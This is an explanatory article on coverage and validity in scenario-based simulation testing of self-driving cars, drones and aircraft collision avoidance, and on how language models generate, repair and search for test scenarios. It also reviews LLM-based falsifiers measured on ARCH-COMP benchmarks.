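# Coverage and validity of test scenarios generated by language models for safety-critical AI

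## Testing safety-critical systems with simulated scenarios

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Self-driving cars are the usual example, along with drones, industrial controllers and the software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Some developers now treat AI agents with access to real tools in much the same way. Developers test all these systems in simulation before deploying them. A computer stages a situation, called a scenario, the system responds, and a rule or a judge decides whether the response was acceptable. This is called scenario-based testing. Engineers have long written scenarios by hand, extracted them from recorded traffic or used an algorithm to vary their parameters. Since about 2023, they have also used language models to write them. Most of the published work concerns automated driving.

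### Why road miles are not enough

The alternative to simulation is to drive a lot and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive. It uses the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark. If a car has a chance $F$ of a fatal failure in any one mile, its chance of completing $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than the benchmark, its developer needs enough miles without a death that a car exactly as bad as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of completing them. Setting $F$ to the benchmark rate gives $n = \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-F)$, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death would increase the distance required. To estimate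 the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

The benchmark US fatality rate has hardly changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Driverless mileage, however, has grown a great deal. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, it had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Strong road evidence about injuries therefore exists for at least one company, but it arrived after the cars were already carrying passengers. Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and uses other methods to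 judge whether a software release is safe enough before it goes out.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of testing autonomous vehicles to the combination of rare dangerous events and an environment that can vary in a very large number of ways. It finds the same combination in aerospace and medical diagnosis. A simulator helps because it can skip uneventful driving and start a few seconds before a dangerous event.

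### One test from start to finish

A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, precisely enough to run in simulation. For example, the car under test is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway when a slower car, doing 22, moves across from the next lane and settles 20 metres in front of it. The scenario specifies the road, the weather, where each car starts, and when the other car begins its lane change.

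The simulator is the program that models the road, the vehicles and the sensors. It loads the scenario and advances it in small time steps, for example a twentieth of a second each. At each step it sends the driving software the data that real sensors would have produced, receives steering and braking commands, and moves every vehicle accordingly. The driving software is the system under test. The car that cuts in is part of the environment, even if other software steers it. When the run ends, a rule or judge called the oracle uses the record to decide whether the run counts as a failure. The simplest oracle checks whether two vehicles touched. The result is the oracle's verdict plus measurements such as the smallest gap during the run. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), following an ISO standard, uses "test case" for a scenario together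 with its pass/fail criteria.

Whether a collision reveals a software fault can depend on the initial gap between the cars. Suppose the rear car is closing on the car ahead at 8 metres per second. To lose that difference within 20 metres, it must brake at $8^2/(2 \times 20) = 1.6$ metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice, so a collision here means something is wrong with the software. If the gap is only 5 metres, half a second of delay uses up 4 of them. Losing the difference within the last metre would take 32 metres per second squared, more than three times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The simple oracle returns the same verdict, collision, for both runs.

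A better oracle is hard to write. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. The car fails under an oracle that checks for traffic violations but passes under one that checks for collisions. The paper uses a continuous measure of safety instead of defining correct driving.

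Tests outside driving have the same parts. For a language-model agent, the scenario might be an inbox that contains a malicious message, the simulator might be a mock email service, and the oracle might be a second language model that reads the transcript.

### Three levels of description

Safety experts describe hazards in words, which must be converted into numbers before a simulator can use them. To address this, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) defined three levels of scenario description in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, and most later work has adopted them.

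A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead of the tested car on a motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 15 metres per second. It can also include a probability distribution for each range and conditions that relate parameters to each other. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck through a bend, and the logical scenario expresses "follows" as the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, such as a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 8 metres per second. Only concrete scenarios can be run, so "scenario" without an adjective usually means a concrete one.

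*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) adds a further step that turns the concrete scenario into an executable one, such as a file in the OpenSCENARIO format that a simulator can load. Engineers can also work in the other direction, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes, by picking concrete scenarios out of a recorded test drive and assigning them to the logical scenarios whose ranges they fall into.

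Scenarios described as "concrete" can differ in how much they specify. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes, such as the initial gap. With a fixed trajectory, the car that cuts in follows its path whatever the tested car does. When only attributes are fixed, the simulator's traffic model determines the rest, so the same scenario may play out differently in two simulators.

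### The search problem

A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even a coarse grid leaves too many to run, since ten parameters with ten values each make ten billion combinations, which would take 19,000 years at one minute per run. A test team can perhaps do a few hundred or a few thousand runs, and wants to use them on scenarios that make the system fail.

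That turns testing into a search, which needs an objective, a number to raise or lower. Graded measures work better than only recording whether a collision occurred, because almost every early run ends without a collision, which leaves the search with nothing to guide its next step. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) lists several common measures, including the smallest distance between the vehicles and the smallest time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if both vehicles hold their speeds (2.5 seconds at the moment of the 20-metre cut-in). Where engineers have written the safety requirement in formal logic, they can use a robustness value, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement and is negative if the run broke it.

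Researchers call this kind of search falsification. It scales to much larger systems than mathematical proof does, but in general it cannot show that no failures exist, and it does not measure how often they happen. A search designed to find crashes may produce 400 of them in 1,000 runs, but that 40% is not an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, researchers start with a probability distribution over traffic conditions and estimate the probability that conditions drawn from it lead to a crash.

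### Methods before language models

Random sampling is the simplest method, and aviation engineers have relied on it for decades. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how they use it. Engineers fit a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, in one case to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They draw encounters from the model, run the collision avoidance system in each, and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If these occur in one in a billion encounters, a reliable estimate of their probability takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then reweights the results, although a good way to bias the draw can be hard to find.

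Evolutionary search drops the estimate and searches for failures directly. It starts with a population of concrete scenarios, runs them, keeps those with the best objective values, and produces the next generation by recombining and slightly altering their parameters. For example, combining a near miss at a 12-metre gap with another on a wet road might produce a scenario with a 12-metre gap on a wet road. The 2021 survey attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its effectiveness when there are many parameters and few runs. Some objectives were already quite specific, such as finding cases in which an emergency braking system recognises a moving object, fails to brake, and hits it at high speed.

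Adaptive stress testing came out of work on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft that was then under development. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from the observation that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. So they look for the most likely path to a failure. A reinforcement-learning agent, meaning a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn reward, picks the disturbances at each time step, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. Its reward is

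$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how far the run ended from a failure) and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Logarithms add up where probabilities multiply, so the highest total belongs to the most probable path, provided that the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough to make the agent secure a failure first. The miss distance is there to guide the early search, when no run has failed yet.

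For ACAS X, the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The simulator combined sensor, aircraft and pilot models, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as too complicated to control every part explicitly. The agent could return to an earlier moment in a simulation by replaying the same seeds. Lee and colleagues ran encounters of two and three aircraft and reported the failures they found to the system's developers.

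All these methods require someone to define the search space first. An evolutionary search over gaps and speeds will never produce a mattress on the road, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, unless an engineer has included a parameter for it. The search also has very little information about what a situation means. The seeds in Lee and colleagues' work are an extreme case, since two neighbouring seeds have nothing in common. Adaptive stress testing does distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which most objectives don't, but only as well as its disturbance model allows. Menzel and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by calling for new tools to generate functional scenarios and turn them into concrete ones.

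### The arrival of language models

Language models fit that gap fairly well. They have trained on large amounts of text, can describe a situation nobody has parameterised, and can write the description out as code. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, chart the papers on generating and analysing scenarios with large pre-trained models month by month, and their chart begins in May 2023. In their view the older methods often gave limited diversity and unrealistic cases. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 91 relevant studies in a search they began in spring 2025. (Both surveys also cover image and video generators.)

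Song and colleagues also record limitations, including that the models generalise poorly to cases that are rare in their data. This is a problem for testing because rare situations are the ones testers want most. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn of scenarios that read well but contain trajectories no vehicle could follow. They also report that the earlier reviews they compared all named validation as a major challenge, because standard measures of a scenario's quality are lacking.

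### What to ask of a generated test

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a scenario in which one vehicle cuts in front of another on a wet motorway, runs it in simulation, and gets a collision. The collision's value as evidence depends on the answers to four questions.

A generated scenario may fail to run, or it may run without matching the request. If the scenario file refers to a lane that the map does not have, the test cannot run. If an engineer requests a scenario in which another car cuts in, the file may instead make that car brake ahead. A collision in that scenario could still expose a genuine fault, but the engineer's list of tested situations would wrongly include a cut-in.

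The failure was very probably the system's fault if the gap was 20 metres, but not if it was 5 metres. For gaps in between, the answer depends on the criterion. Researchers may judge fault by whether a competent driver could have avoided the collision or by whether the tested car broke a traffic rule, and these criteria can give different answers for the same run.

A test scenario may be physically impossible, such as one in which a car crosses a whole lane in a tenth of a second, which would mean moving sideways at over 100 kilometres per hour. Other scenarios are possible but so improbable that no designer would plan for them. Whether a scenario could occur is a separate question from whether the system is at fault, because a system can mishandle an impossible situation even when it had ample time to respond well.

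A test result from one simulator may not hold outside it. If the simulated wet road has too much grip, the simulation leaves out collisions that would happen on a real one. If the simulated camera images are poor, the software may miss a car that it would detect in reality. Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. Katz and colleagues report that during the development of ACAS Xa, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to correct their simulation tools. A nine-month evaluation in normal operations then showed that the alerting logic needed further changes.

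All four questions apply to individual scenarios, while coverage and diversity, which the literature often reports alongside them, are properties of a whole set of tests. Coverage is the share of a stated set of situations that the tests exercise. Diversity is how much the scenarios, or the failures they cause, differ from one another. A thousand collisions can each be realistic, avoidable and reproducible on a test track, but if they are all cut-ins with a gap between 11 and 12 metres, the team has probably found the same fault each time. Another set may cover every road type and weather condition in which the car is meant to operate, but be unrealistic because each scenario includes a vehicle that moves in a way no vehicle can.

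## Turning text into runnable tests

The simplest way to use a language model for testing is to have it turn a text, such as a crash report, a traffic rule or a one-line request, into a scenario. The model picks out the road layout, the vehicles and what each one does, and writes these in a format that other software can read. A checker rejects or repairs faulty output, and the simulator runs whatever passes. This is called open-loop generation because the model writes each scenario without using the results of earlier ones.

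The test format can be as simple as a JSON file, a plain-text list of named fields and their values. A schema specifies which fields the file must contain and which values each may take. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard, describes the vehicles and then a storyboard of actions, each with the condition that triggers it. In Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, a program can give a range instead of a number, and each run then draws a new value from that range. Writing such files by hand is slow. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Text2Scenario* that a basic car-following scenario takes more than 200 lines of code. In their experiment, human experts needed over ten minutes per scenario on average, while their system took about 55 seconds with GPT-4.

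### One crash report, step by step

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) starts from crash reports in a US government database. In one of them, case 128697, a Volkswagen New Beetle was travelling west on a two-lane road on a cloudy day. The driver of an oncoming Chevrolet Monte Carlo reportedly fell asleep and drifted across the centre line, and the cars collided head-on.

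The language model, GPT-4o mini, receives this summary together with the police sketch and the relevant traffic rules. Its prompt contains the grammar of the output format, a list of permitted terms and a worked example. For the road type, the model can choose terms such as "straight", "intersection" or "curve". The format has no place for coordinates, and the prompt instructs the model to leave out trajectories. A second prompt instructs the model to compare its draft with the sources and correct it. Because the same model writes and checks the draft, it may repeat its own misreading of a sketch.

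Ordinary code does the rest, by filling in a Scenic template. If the Beetle is the tested car, the conversion goes roughly like this:

| Crash report | Restricted format | Simulator setting |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | daytime | 12:00 |
| Cloudy | cloudy | "CloudyNoon" weather preset |
| Two-lane, two-way road | straight, two lanes | A rural map, Town02 |
| Volkswagen New Beetle | car | Lincoln MKZ, the default |
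| Chevrolet Monte Carlo | car | A model picked at random from a pool |
| Travelling the other way | opposite direction | Placed in the oncoming lane |
| No speeds given | no field | 10 metres per second, varied from 8 to 12 |

The CARLA simulator then runs the scenario with Autoware, an open-source driving system, controlling the tested car. A monitor checks the run against 11 California traffic rules.

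The last row of the table matters most for the result. Suppose the Monte Carlo crosses the centre line 40 metres from the tested car. The tested car has 2.5 seconds to react if both cars are travelling at 8 metres per second, but only 1.7 seconds if both are travelling at 12. The crash summary gives neither the distance nor the speeds, so whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision depends on the template's values. The template's defaults also tend to make the scenario more dangerous. When a report does not say which way the other vehicle was heading, the converter assumes the opposite direction, which Safa and colleagues label the "highest risk configuration".

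### How much to leave to the model

A developer could skip the restricted format and ask the model for a complete script. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, tested this on 123 scenario descriptions, most of them from US crash typologies and United Nations vehicle regulations. When the model wrote whole Scenic scripts with the help of retrieved examples, 16% compiled. Assembling scripts from stored snippets raised the rate to 30%. Their own system writes the script in pieces, starting with the map and weather, then the road layout, the tested car, the other objects and the ending conditions. At each step, the model receives the relevant code written so far. With this system, 76% of scripts compiled. They attribute the low rates of earlier systems partly to pieces that are valid separately but incompatible together.

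Other systems leave less of the work to the model. In *PlannerForge* (2026), the model interprets the request and chooses which vehicle to test, while conventional tools build the map and the trajectories, so the model cannot invent a lane. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) likewise uses the model only for translation. In *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the model reads an accident report, assigns each of the other vehicles one of seven positions relative to the tested car, and describes its behaviour as a sequence of actions chosen from a list of 13. A program then searches the map for a stretch of road that fits. Finally, the model writes the OpenSCENARIO fragments for speeds, signals and events, which go into a template.

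A fixed vocabulary can also cause failures. Cai and colleagues' system matches the model's output against a library of prepared code, and a term missing from the library leaves a gap in the file. In one of their examples, a model writes "straight forward" where the library has "go forward". They added a prompt to correct such mismatches, but results still varied widely between models. GPT-4 produced executable scenarios 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 20% and Yi-34B-Chat 5%. Yi had extracted 88% of the scenario elements correctly, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5, so understanding the text was evidently not its main problem. Each scenario has up to 17 elements, and a model that extracts them correctly but paraphrases the library's terms could produce this pattern.

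All three of those models are now old. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) repeats the comparison between free code and a restricted language with models from October 2026. In the free version, the model writes code that scores how far the vehicles' motion departs from the description, and an optimiser adjusts the motion to improve the score. In the restricted version, the model writes a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on how quantities change over time. Both versions have the same repair loop. The restricted version produced more valid scenarios with each of the models reported:

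| Model | Specification | Free code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 34 | 5 of 34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 42 | 8 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32 of 168 | 16 of 168 |

The evidence for the restricted language is weaker than its consistent advantage suggests. The uncertainty interval around each difference includes zero, and the two versions also optimise the motion differently, so the language may not account for the whole gap. Even the best combination of a current model, a formal language and a repair loop failed two times out of three.

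### Checks and repair

Cai and colleagues' system writes each scenario once and gets no feedback on whether it runs. The human experts in the same study had a near-perfect success rate, which Cai and colleagues attribute to their freedom to test and debug until the script worked. A repair loop similarly lets the model correct its errors. Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one for drones in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. Their validator looks for missing fields and values outside a set range, such as an altitude above 400 feet, and returns the specific errors to the model for another attempt. The driving benchmark *AgentDrive* (2026) has a similar loop that stops after a fixed number of retries.

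More elaborate checks include physics. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025), in *UAVBench*, generated 50,000 drone missions and put them through a chain of checks on format, geometry, physical feasibility and safety. Waypoints must lie inside the permitted airspace, drones in a swarm must keep a minimum distance, and the controls must suit the aircraft. The energy check requires that

$$\sum_k P_k\,\Delta t \le (1-r)\,E_b \times 3600$$

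where $P_k$ is the power drawn at step $k$ in watts, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step in seconds, $E_b$ is the battery's capacity in watt-hours and $r$ is the share held in reserve. A drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and a 20% reserve has 288,000 joules to spend. At a steady 200 watts it can fly for 24 minutes, and the check rejects any longer mission.

The usefulness of such checks depends on the limits chosen. Ferrag and colleagues require at least 600 simulation steps, to exclude trivially short flights, but allow steps as short as 0.01 seconds. A six-second mission therefore satisfies both rules, although they say real missions typically last several minutes.

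Repair can also change what a scenario tests. If a file places a cutting-in car in a lane that the map lacks, the model can satisfy the checker by moving the car to another lane or by deleting it. *PlannerForge* fills some missing or invalid fields with default values, which keeps the scenario runnable but may replace the condition that the engineer asked for. When a report lacks a vehicle's actions or position, Ji and colleagues' system instead flags the gap and generates nothing, but it still fills in unstated speeds, using 6 metres per second for a car.

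### Exact values and ranges

A crash report seldom gives exact speeds and distances, so a scenario with a single value for each is more precise than its source. Ranges better reflect this uncertainty and help testers find the point at which a system starts to fail, which a single run cannot show. Safa and colleagues drew 2,000 variations of each scenario from the ranges in their template, but in every variation of the Beetle crash, two cars on a straight road still meet head-on.

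Ji and colleagues write exact values first and vary them afterwards. They began with 387 reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in California and removed rear-end collisions and near-duplicates, which left 33 starting scenarios. They turned these into 4,373 files by changing speeds, weather, vehicle types and other features. Some changes, such as replacing a car with a bicycle, are so large that the file no longer describes the reported accident. It may still be a good test, but the report can no longer be used to show that it is realistic.

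### Parsing, running and matching the text

Researchers use words such as "valid" and "executable" for three different results: the software can read (parse) the file, the run completes, or the run shows what the text described. A test can achieve one of these results and still fail to achieve the next.

Cai and colleagues distinguish files that failed to load from runs that broke off. Files failed to load mostly because the model had chosen terms outside the library. Runs broke off because parameter values that were each legal contradicted one another. A third kind of failure turned up when people watched the videos. One file loaded and ran, but its scenario of a vehicle losing control on a wet road looked unrealistic because the simulation barely showed the water and the file did not set the road's friction.

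The drone study shows how much results can depend on the definition. Duvvuru and colleagues report that the scripts for all 25 of their scenarios were valid and executable. They established this by applying the format and range rules described above to hypothetical drones for five uses, such as search and rescue and parcel delivery. Their simulator flights came from a separate city-surveillance example.

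Matching the text is the hardest of the three to measure, and the published figures are harder to compare than they look. Cai and colleagues asked 15 students to rate 23 of their 368 scenarios from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.97 for fidelity to the description and 0.95 for the rationality of the driving. On the full set, however, GPT-4 had extracted the other vehicles' speed behaviour correctly only 74% of the time and their lane behaviour 77%. One possible reason for the gap is that the students rated videos, and a scenario that never ran has none. The sample is also small, so even if all 23 scenarios had been flawless, up to about 12% of the full set could plausibly have been badly wrong.

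Ji and colleagues found that all 33 of their starting scenarios ran and that 31 matched the accident report. But their model had placed the other vehicles correctly in only 88% of cases and got the sequence of events right in 90%, and the team corrected the errors by hand before generating the files. The 31 out of 33 therefore reflects the model's output after human correction. In the two mismatches, the other vehicle acted at the wrong moment, which matters because half a second can separate a collision from a near miss.

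Safa and colleagues report the highest extraction accuracy, between 97% and 100% for each part of the scenario, measured against human-written versions of 50 cases. High accuracy is easier to achieve with their format because it uses categories such as "cloudy" and "opposite direction" and leaves out speeds and trajectories. It is harder to establish whether the simulated crash resembles the real one. Two assessors judged this for 20 samples from the 2,000 variations, and for two of the road layouts, more than 80% of the ratings were a full match.

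A scenario can also match its text because the source records were filtered and grouped first. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 US records of crashes involving automated vehicles. They removed records with redacted narratives, then those with movements that their simulator could not easily reproduce, which left 235. They grouped these into 20 clusters and had GPT-5.2 write one scenario for each. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the intended road type, vehicle movements and presence or absence of roadworks.

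Before generating a scenario, though, the model had paraphrased the crash narrative to suit the simulator. The team had given the simulator two irregular behaviours for other cars, sudden braking and accelerating before braking, and in several of the rewritten crashes a car accelerates and then brakes abruptly. For one cluster the records contained no useful description, so the model made up a collision in which a car enters a junction against its signal. Parashar and Fan present this as a strength, because it supplies plausible scenarios where records are missing. But the rewriting and invention mean that the 17 matches are to a few categories, and that some of the tests are only loosely "based on real-world failures".

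### Why a faithful scenario may be a poor test

The three measures cover whether a generator's files parse, whether its runs complete, and whether each run shows what the text described. None of them measures whether a good driving system and a bad one would get different results, which is what makes a test informative. A generator could score 100% on all three with a thousand scenarios in which the tested car follows another at a steady speed on a dry, otherwise empty road, and almost any system would pass them all. It could also score 100% with a thousand cut-ins at 5 metres, like the one in the previous section, which every system would fail.

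Reproducing the events in a crash report has the same weakness. Safa and colleagues report that their scenarios consistently triggered the intended traffic violations. In the Beetle crash, the violation is the Monte Carlo's drift across the centre line. If the Beetle is the tested car, the script steers the Monte Carlo, so the violation will occur however Autoware drives. In another of their cases, a crash caused by brake failure, the scenario forced a vehicle into the junction instead of letting it stop. Runs like these show that the generator works, but to learn something about Autoware, a tester would have to look at how it responded.

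Fidelity to a crash report can even work against the purpose of the test. A run that fully matches the Beetle report must end in a head-on collision, but a good driving system might brake or swerve and avoid it. Parashar and Fan list as a limitation that the tested car follows its own driving policy, which stops them from replicating its movements in the original crash. However, the car must be free to make its own decisions, because if it follows a recorded path into a collision, there are no decisions to assess.

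Human ratings of usefulness do not settle the matter either. Duvvuru and colleagues had two of the paper's authors rate the 25 drone scenarios, and both judged every one relevant and useful. The paper reports perfect agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 1, but kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same answer. Its formula is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. We also cannot tell from the ratings whether the raters would have recognised a useless scenario, because they never called one useless. Their written comments were more informative. Both noticed that many scenarios shared a "Similar Flavor". For example, a drone avoiding obstacles over flooded ground and one avoiding them in smoke differ in setting but mostly test the same ability.

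Ji and colleagues provide better evidence that some of their tests were informative, though it has little to do with fidelity. They compared runs of similar scenarios with different starting positions and found that Autoware sometimes failed to set off when it began in the opposite lane. They traced the failure to the source code, where one planning module produced several paths and another waited for a path with a matching identifier but never received one. The accident reports had supplied the initial situation, but the fault appeared only when the starting position was changed.

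## Search guided by the results of earlier runs

Ji and colleagues found the Autoware fault by running many variants of a scenario and then comparing the results. In closed-loop generation, results are compared during testing. The generator writes a scenario, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the prompt for the next scenario. If a cut-in at 20 metres ends in a near miss, the generator can try 15 metres next.

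Researchers first used language models this way on ordinary optimisation problems. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), in which the prompt lists earlier solutions with their scores and the model proposes new ones. The method solved some small problems but got stuck when the objective was too bumpy for the model to find a direction of improvement. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found it ineffective with small models. Both limits matter for safety testing, where objectives are often bumpy and researchers often choose small models to keep costs down.

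### Turning a requirement into a score

For control systems such as engines and autopilots, the score that guides the search is often a robustness value, which a program calculates from a requirement written in signal temporal logic. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the standard definition, which builds the value up from the parts of the requirement.

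The smallest part is an inequality, such as "speed ≤ 120". Its robustness at time $t$ is the remaining margin, $120 - \text{speed}(t)$. Larger requirements follow these rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\text{not } A,\, t) &= -\rho(A, t)\\
\rho(A \text{ and } B,\, t) &= \min\big(\rho(A,t),\ \rho(B,t)\big)\\
\rho(\text{always}_{[a,b]}\, A,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(A, t')\\
\rho(\text{eventually}_{[a,b]}\, A,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(A, t')
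\end{aligned}$$

Robustness is therefore the lowest value at any moment for a requirement that must always hold, and the highest value for one that must hold at some point.

The rules also cover conditional requirements. One benchmark requires that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay at or below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" is the same as "not (A and not B)", so its robustness is $\max(-\rho(A), \rho(B))$. Suppose a run reaches a speed of 36 within 4 seconds but its engine peaks at 3,400. The speed margin is −1 and the engine margin is −400, so the robustness is $\max(400, -1) = 400$. A gentler run that peaks at 2,500 revolutions and a speed of 30 scores $\max(-500, 5) = 5$. The search will favor the gentler run because its score is lower, although the faster run has already met one of the two conditions for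 a violation. The margins also differ in scale, with the engine margin in hundreds and the speed margin in single units. At least one tool, ForeSee, exists largely to deal with this difference in scale.

### The model as optimiser

In LLM-Falsifier, a system by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a language model chooses the test inputs directly. In their running example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission starts from rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is 120 minus the highest speed in that period.

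A test consists of ten numbers. Seven set the throttle, from 0 to 100, at evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds, and three set the brake in the same way. The simulator draws a smooth curve through the points. One test applies full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards, and no brake. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about +0.42. The throttle is already easing off by then, because the third point falls at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.21, so the search has found a violation.

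In each round, the model proposes one set of ten numbers, the simulator runs it, and a monitor calculates the robustness. The prompt lists the ten latest attempts in order. OPRO instead generates several candidates at a time and keeps only the best, which would be wasteful when each candidate requires a simulation.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, each containing everything in the one before. The first lists the numbered inputs, their ranges, and the robustness of earlier attempts. The second adds the requirement and the names of the variables, such as "throttle" and "speed". The third adds the output over time, sampled at the moments when the inputs are set. The fourth adds the critical time point, the moment that determined the robustness value.

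For the speed limit, the critical time is when the car was fastest. In the near miss that was at 20 seconds, which falls between two of the sampled moments, so the third prompt would leave out the most useful number. Finding the critical time takes more care when requirements are nested. Suppose a signal must, at every moment in the first 10 seconds, rise above zero at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. In the paper's example, the worst moment to start waiting is 2 seconds, but the best value within that wait, which comes at 3 seconds, sets the robustness. The critical time is therefore 3 seconds. Lowering the signal there reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

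The comparison used a small model, GPT-5 nano, with ten attempts at each requirement and at most 100 simulations per attempt. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets:

| Prompt contains | Speed limit (AT1) | Conditional limit (AT6b) | Chasing Cars (CC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and scores | 25.2 (9) | 60.2 (5) | 12.0 (10) |
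| + names and requirement | 1.4 (10) | 50.7 (9) | 59.0 (5) |
| + output values | 1.4 (10) | 14.2 (10) | 49.5 (4) |
| + critical time | 1.2 (10) | 9.3 (10) | 29.0 (7) |

For the speed limit, nearly all of the benefit came from the names. An open model's reasoning on the same task shows why: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." For the conditional limit, the output values made more difference, probably because the model had to balance two quantities and needed to see how far off each one was. On CC5, however, the model did best when it was given the least information. The names may have led it to use simulations on a plausible but wrong strategy.

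### Results against established tools

The main comparison used GPT-5 mini and 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that search for violations. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of them, including two ties. The ranking puts the number of successful attempts first and the average number of simulations second. On six requirements, the model's first proposal was a violation in all ten attempts. Here is a selection, in the same format as before:

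| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best competition tool | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 1.0 (10) | 4.8 (10) | none |
| AT6b (conditional limit) | 4.7 (10) | 6.2 (10) | 251.3 (10) |
| CC2 (Chasing Cars) | 1.0 (10) | 3.0 (10) | 15.4 (10) |
| NNx (neural-network controller) | 1.0 (10) | 192.3 (10) | none |
| CC4 (Chasing Cars) | 58.6 (5) | 176.7 (10) | none |
| NN (neural-network controller) | 97.0 (1) | 2.0 (10) | 38.6 (10) |
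| AT54 (gear changes) | none | 2.4 (10) | 932.0 (3) |

The other tools could use up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and LLM-Falsifier only 100. The lower limit cannot have helped it take its 14 first places, because it succeeded in every attempt on all of them. However, some of its leads are small, such as 4.7 simulations against 6.2, and are based on ten attempts each.

The lower simulation limit may explain the language model's failures on the gear requirement, but it doesn't explain those on NN, where random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average. If each random draw has a 1 in 38.6 chance of success, 100 draws will include at least one success about 93% of the time. The language model succeeded in one attempt out of ten, much worse than random sampling would have done under the same limit.

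LLM-Falsifier found no violations of four of the requirements. Two of them concern the gear, which takes only whole values, so the robustness stays at a level such as 0.5 however the throttle changes. The feedback therefore gives the language model little indication of which changes lead towards a violation. FReaK, the best competition tool on both requirements, builds a simplified mathematical model of the system from earlier runs and searches that model instead of the system.

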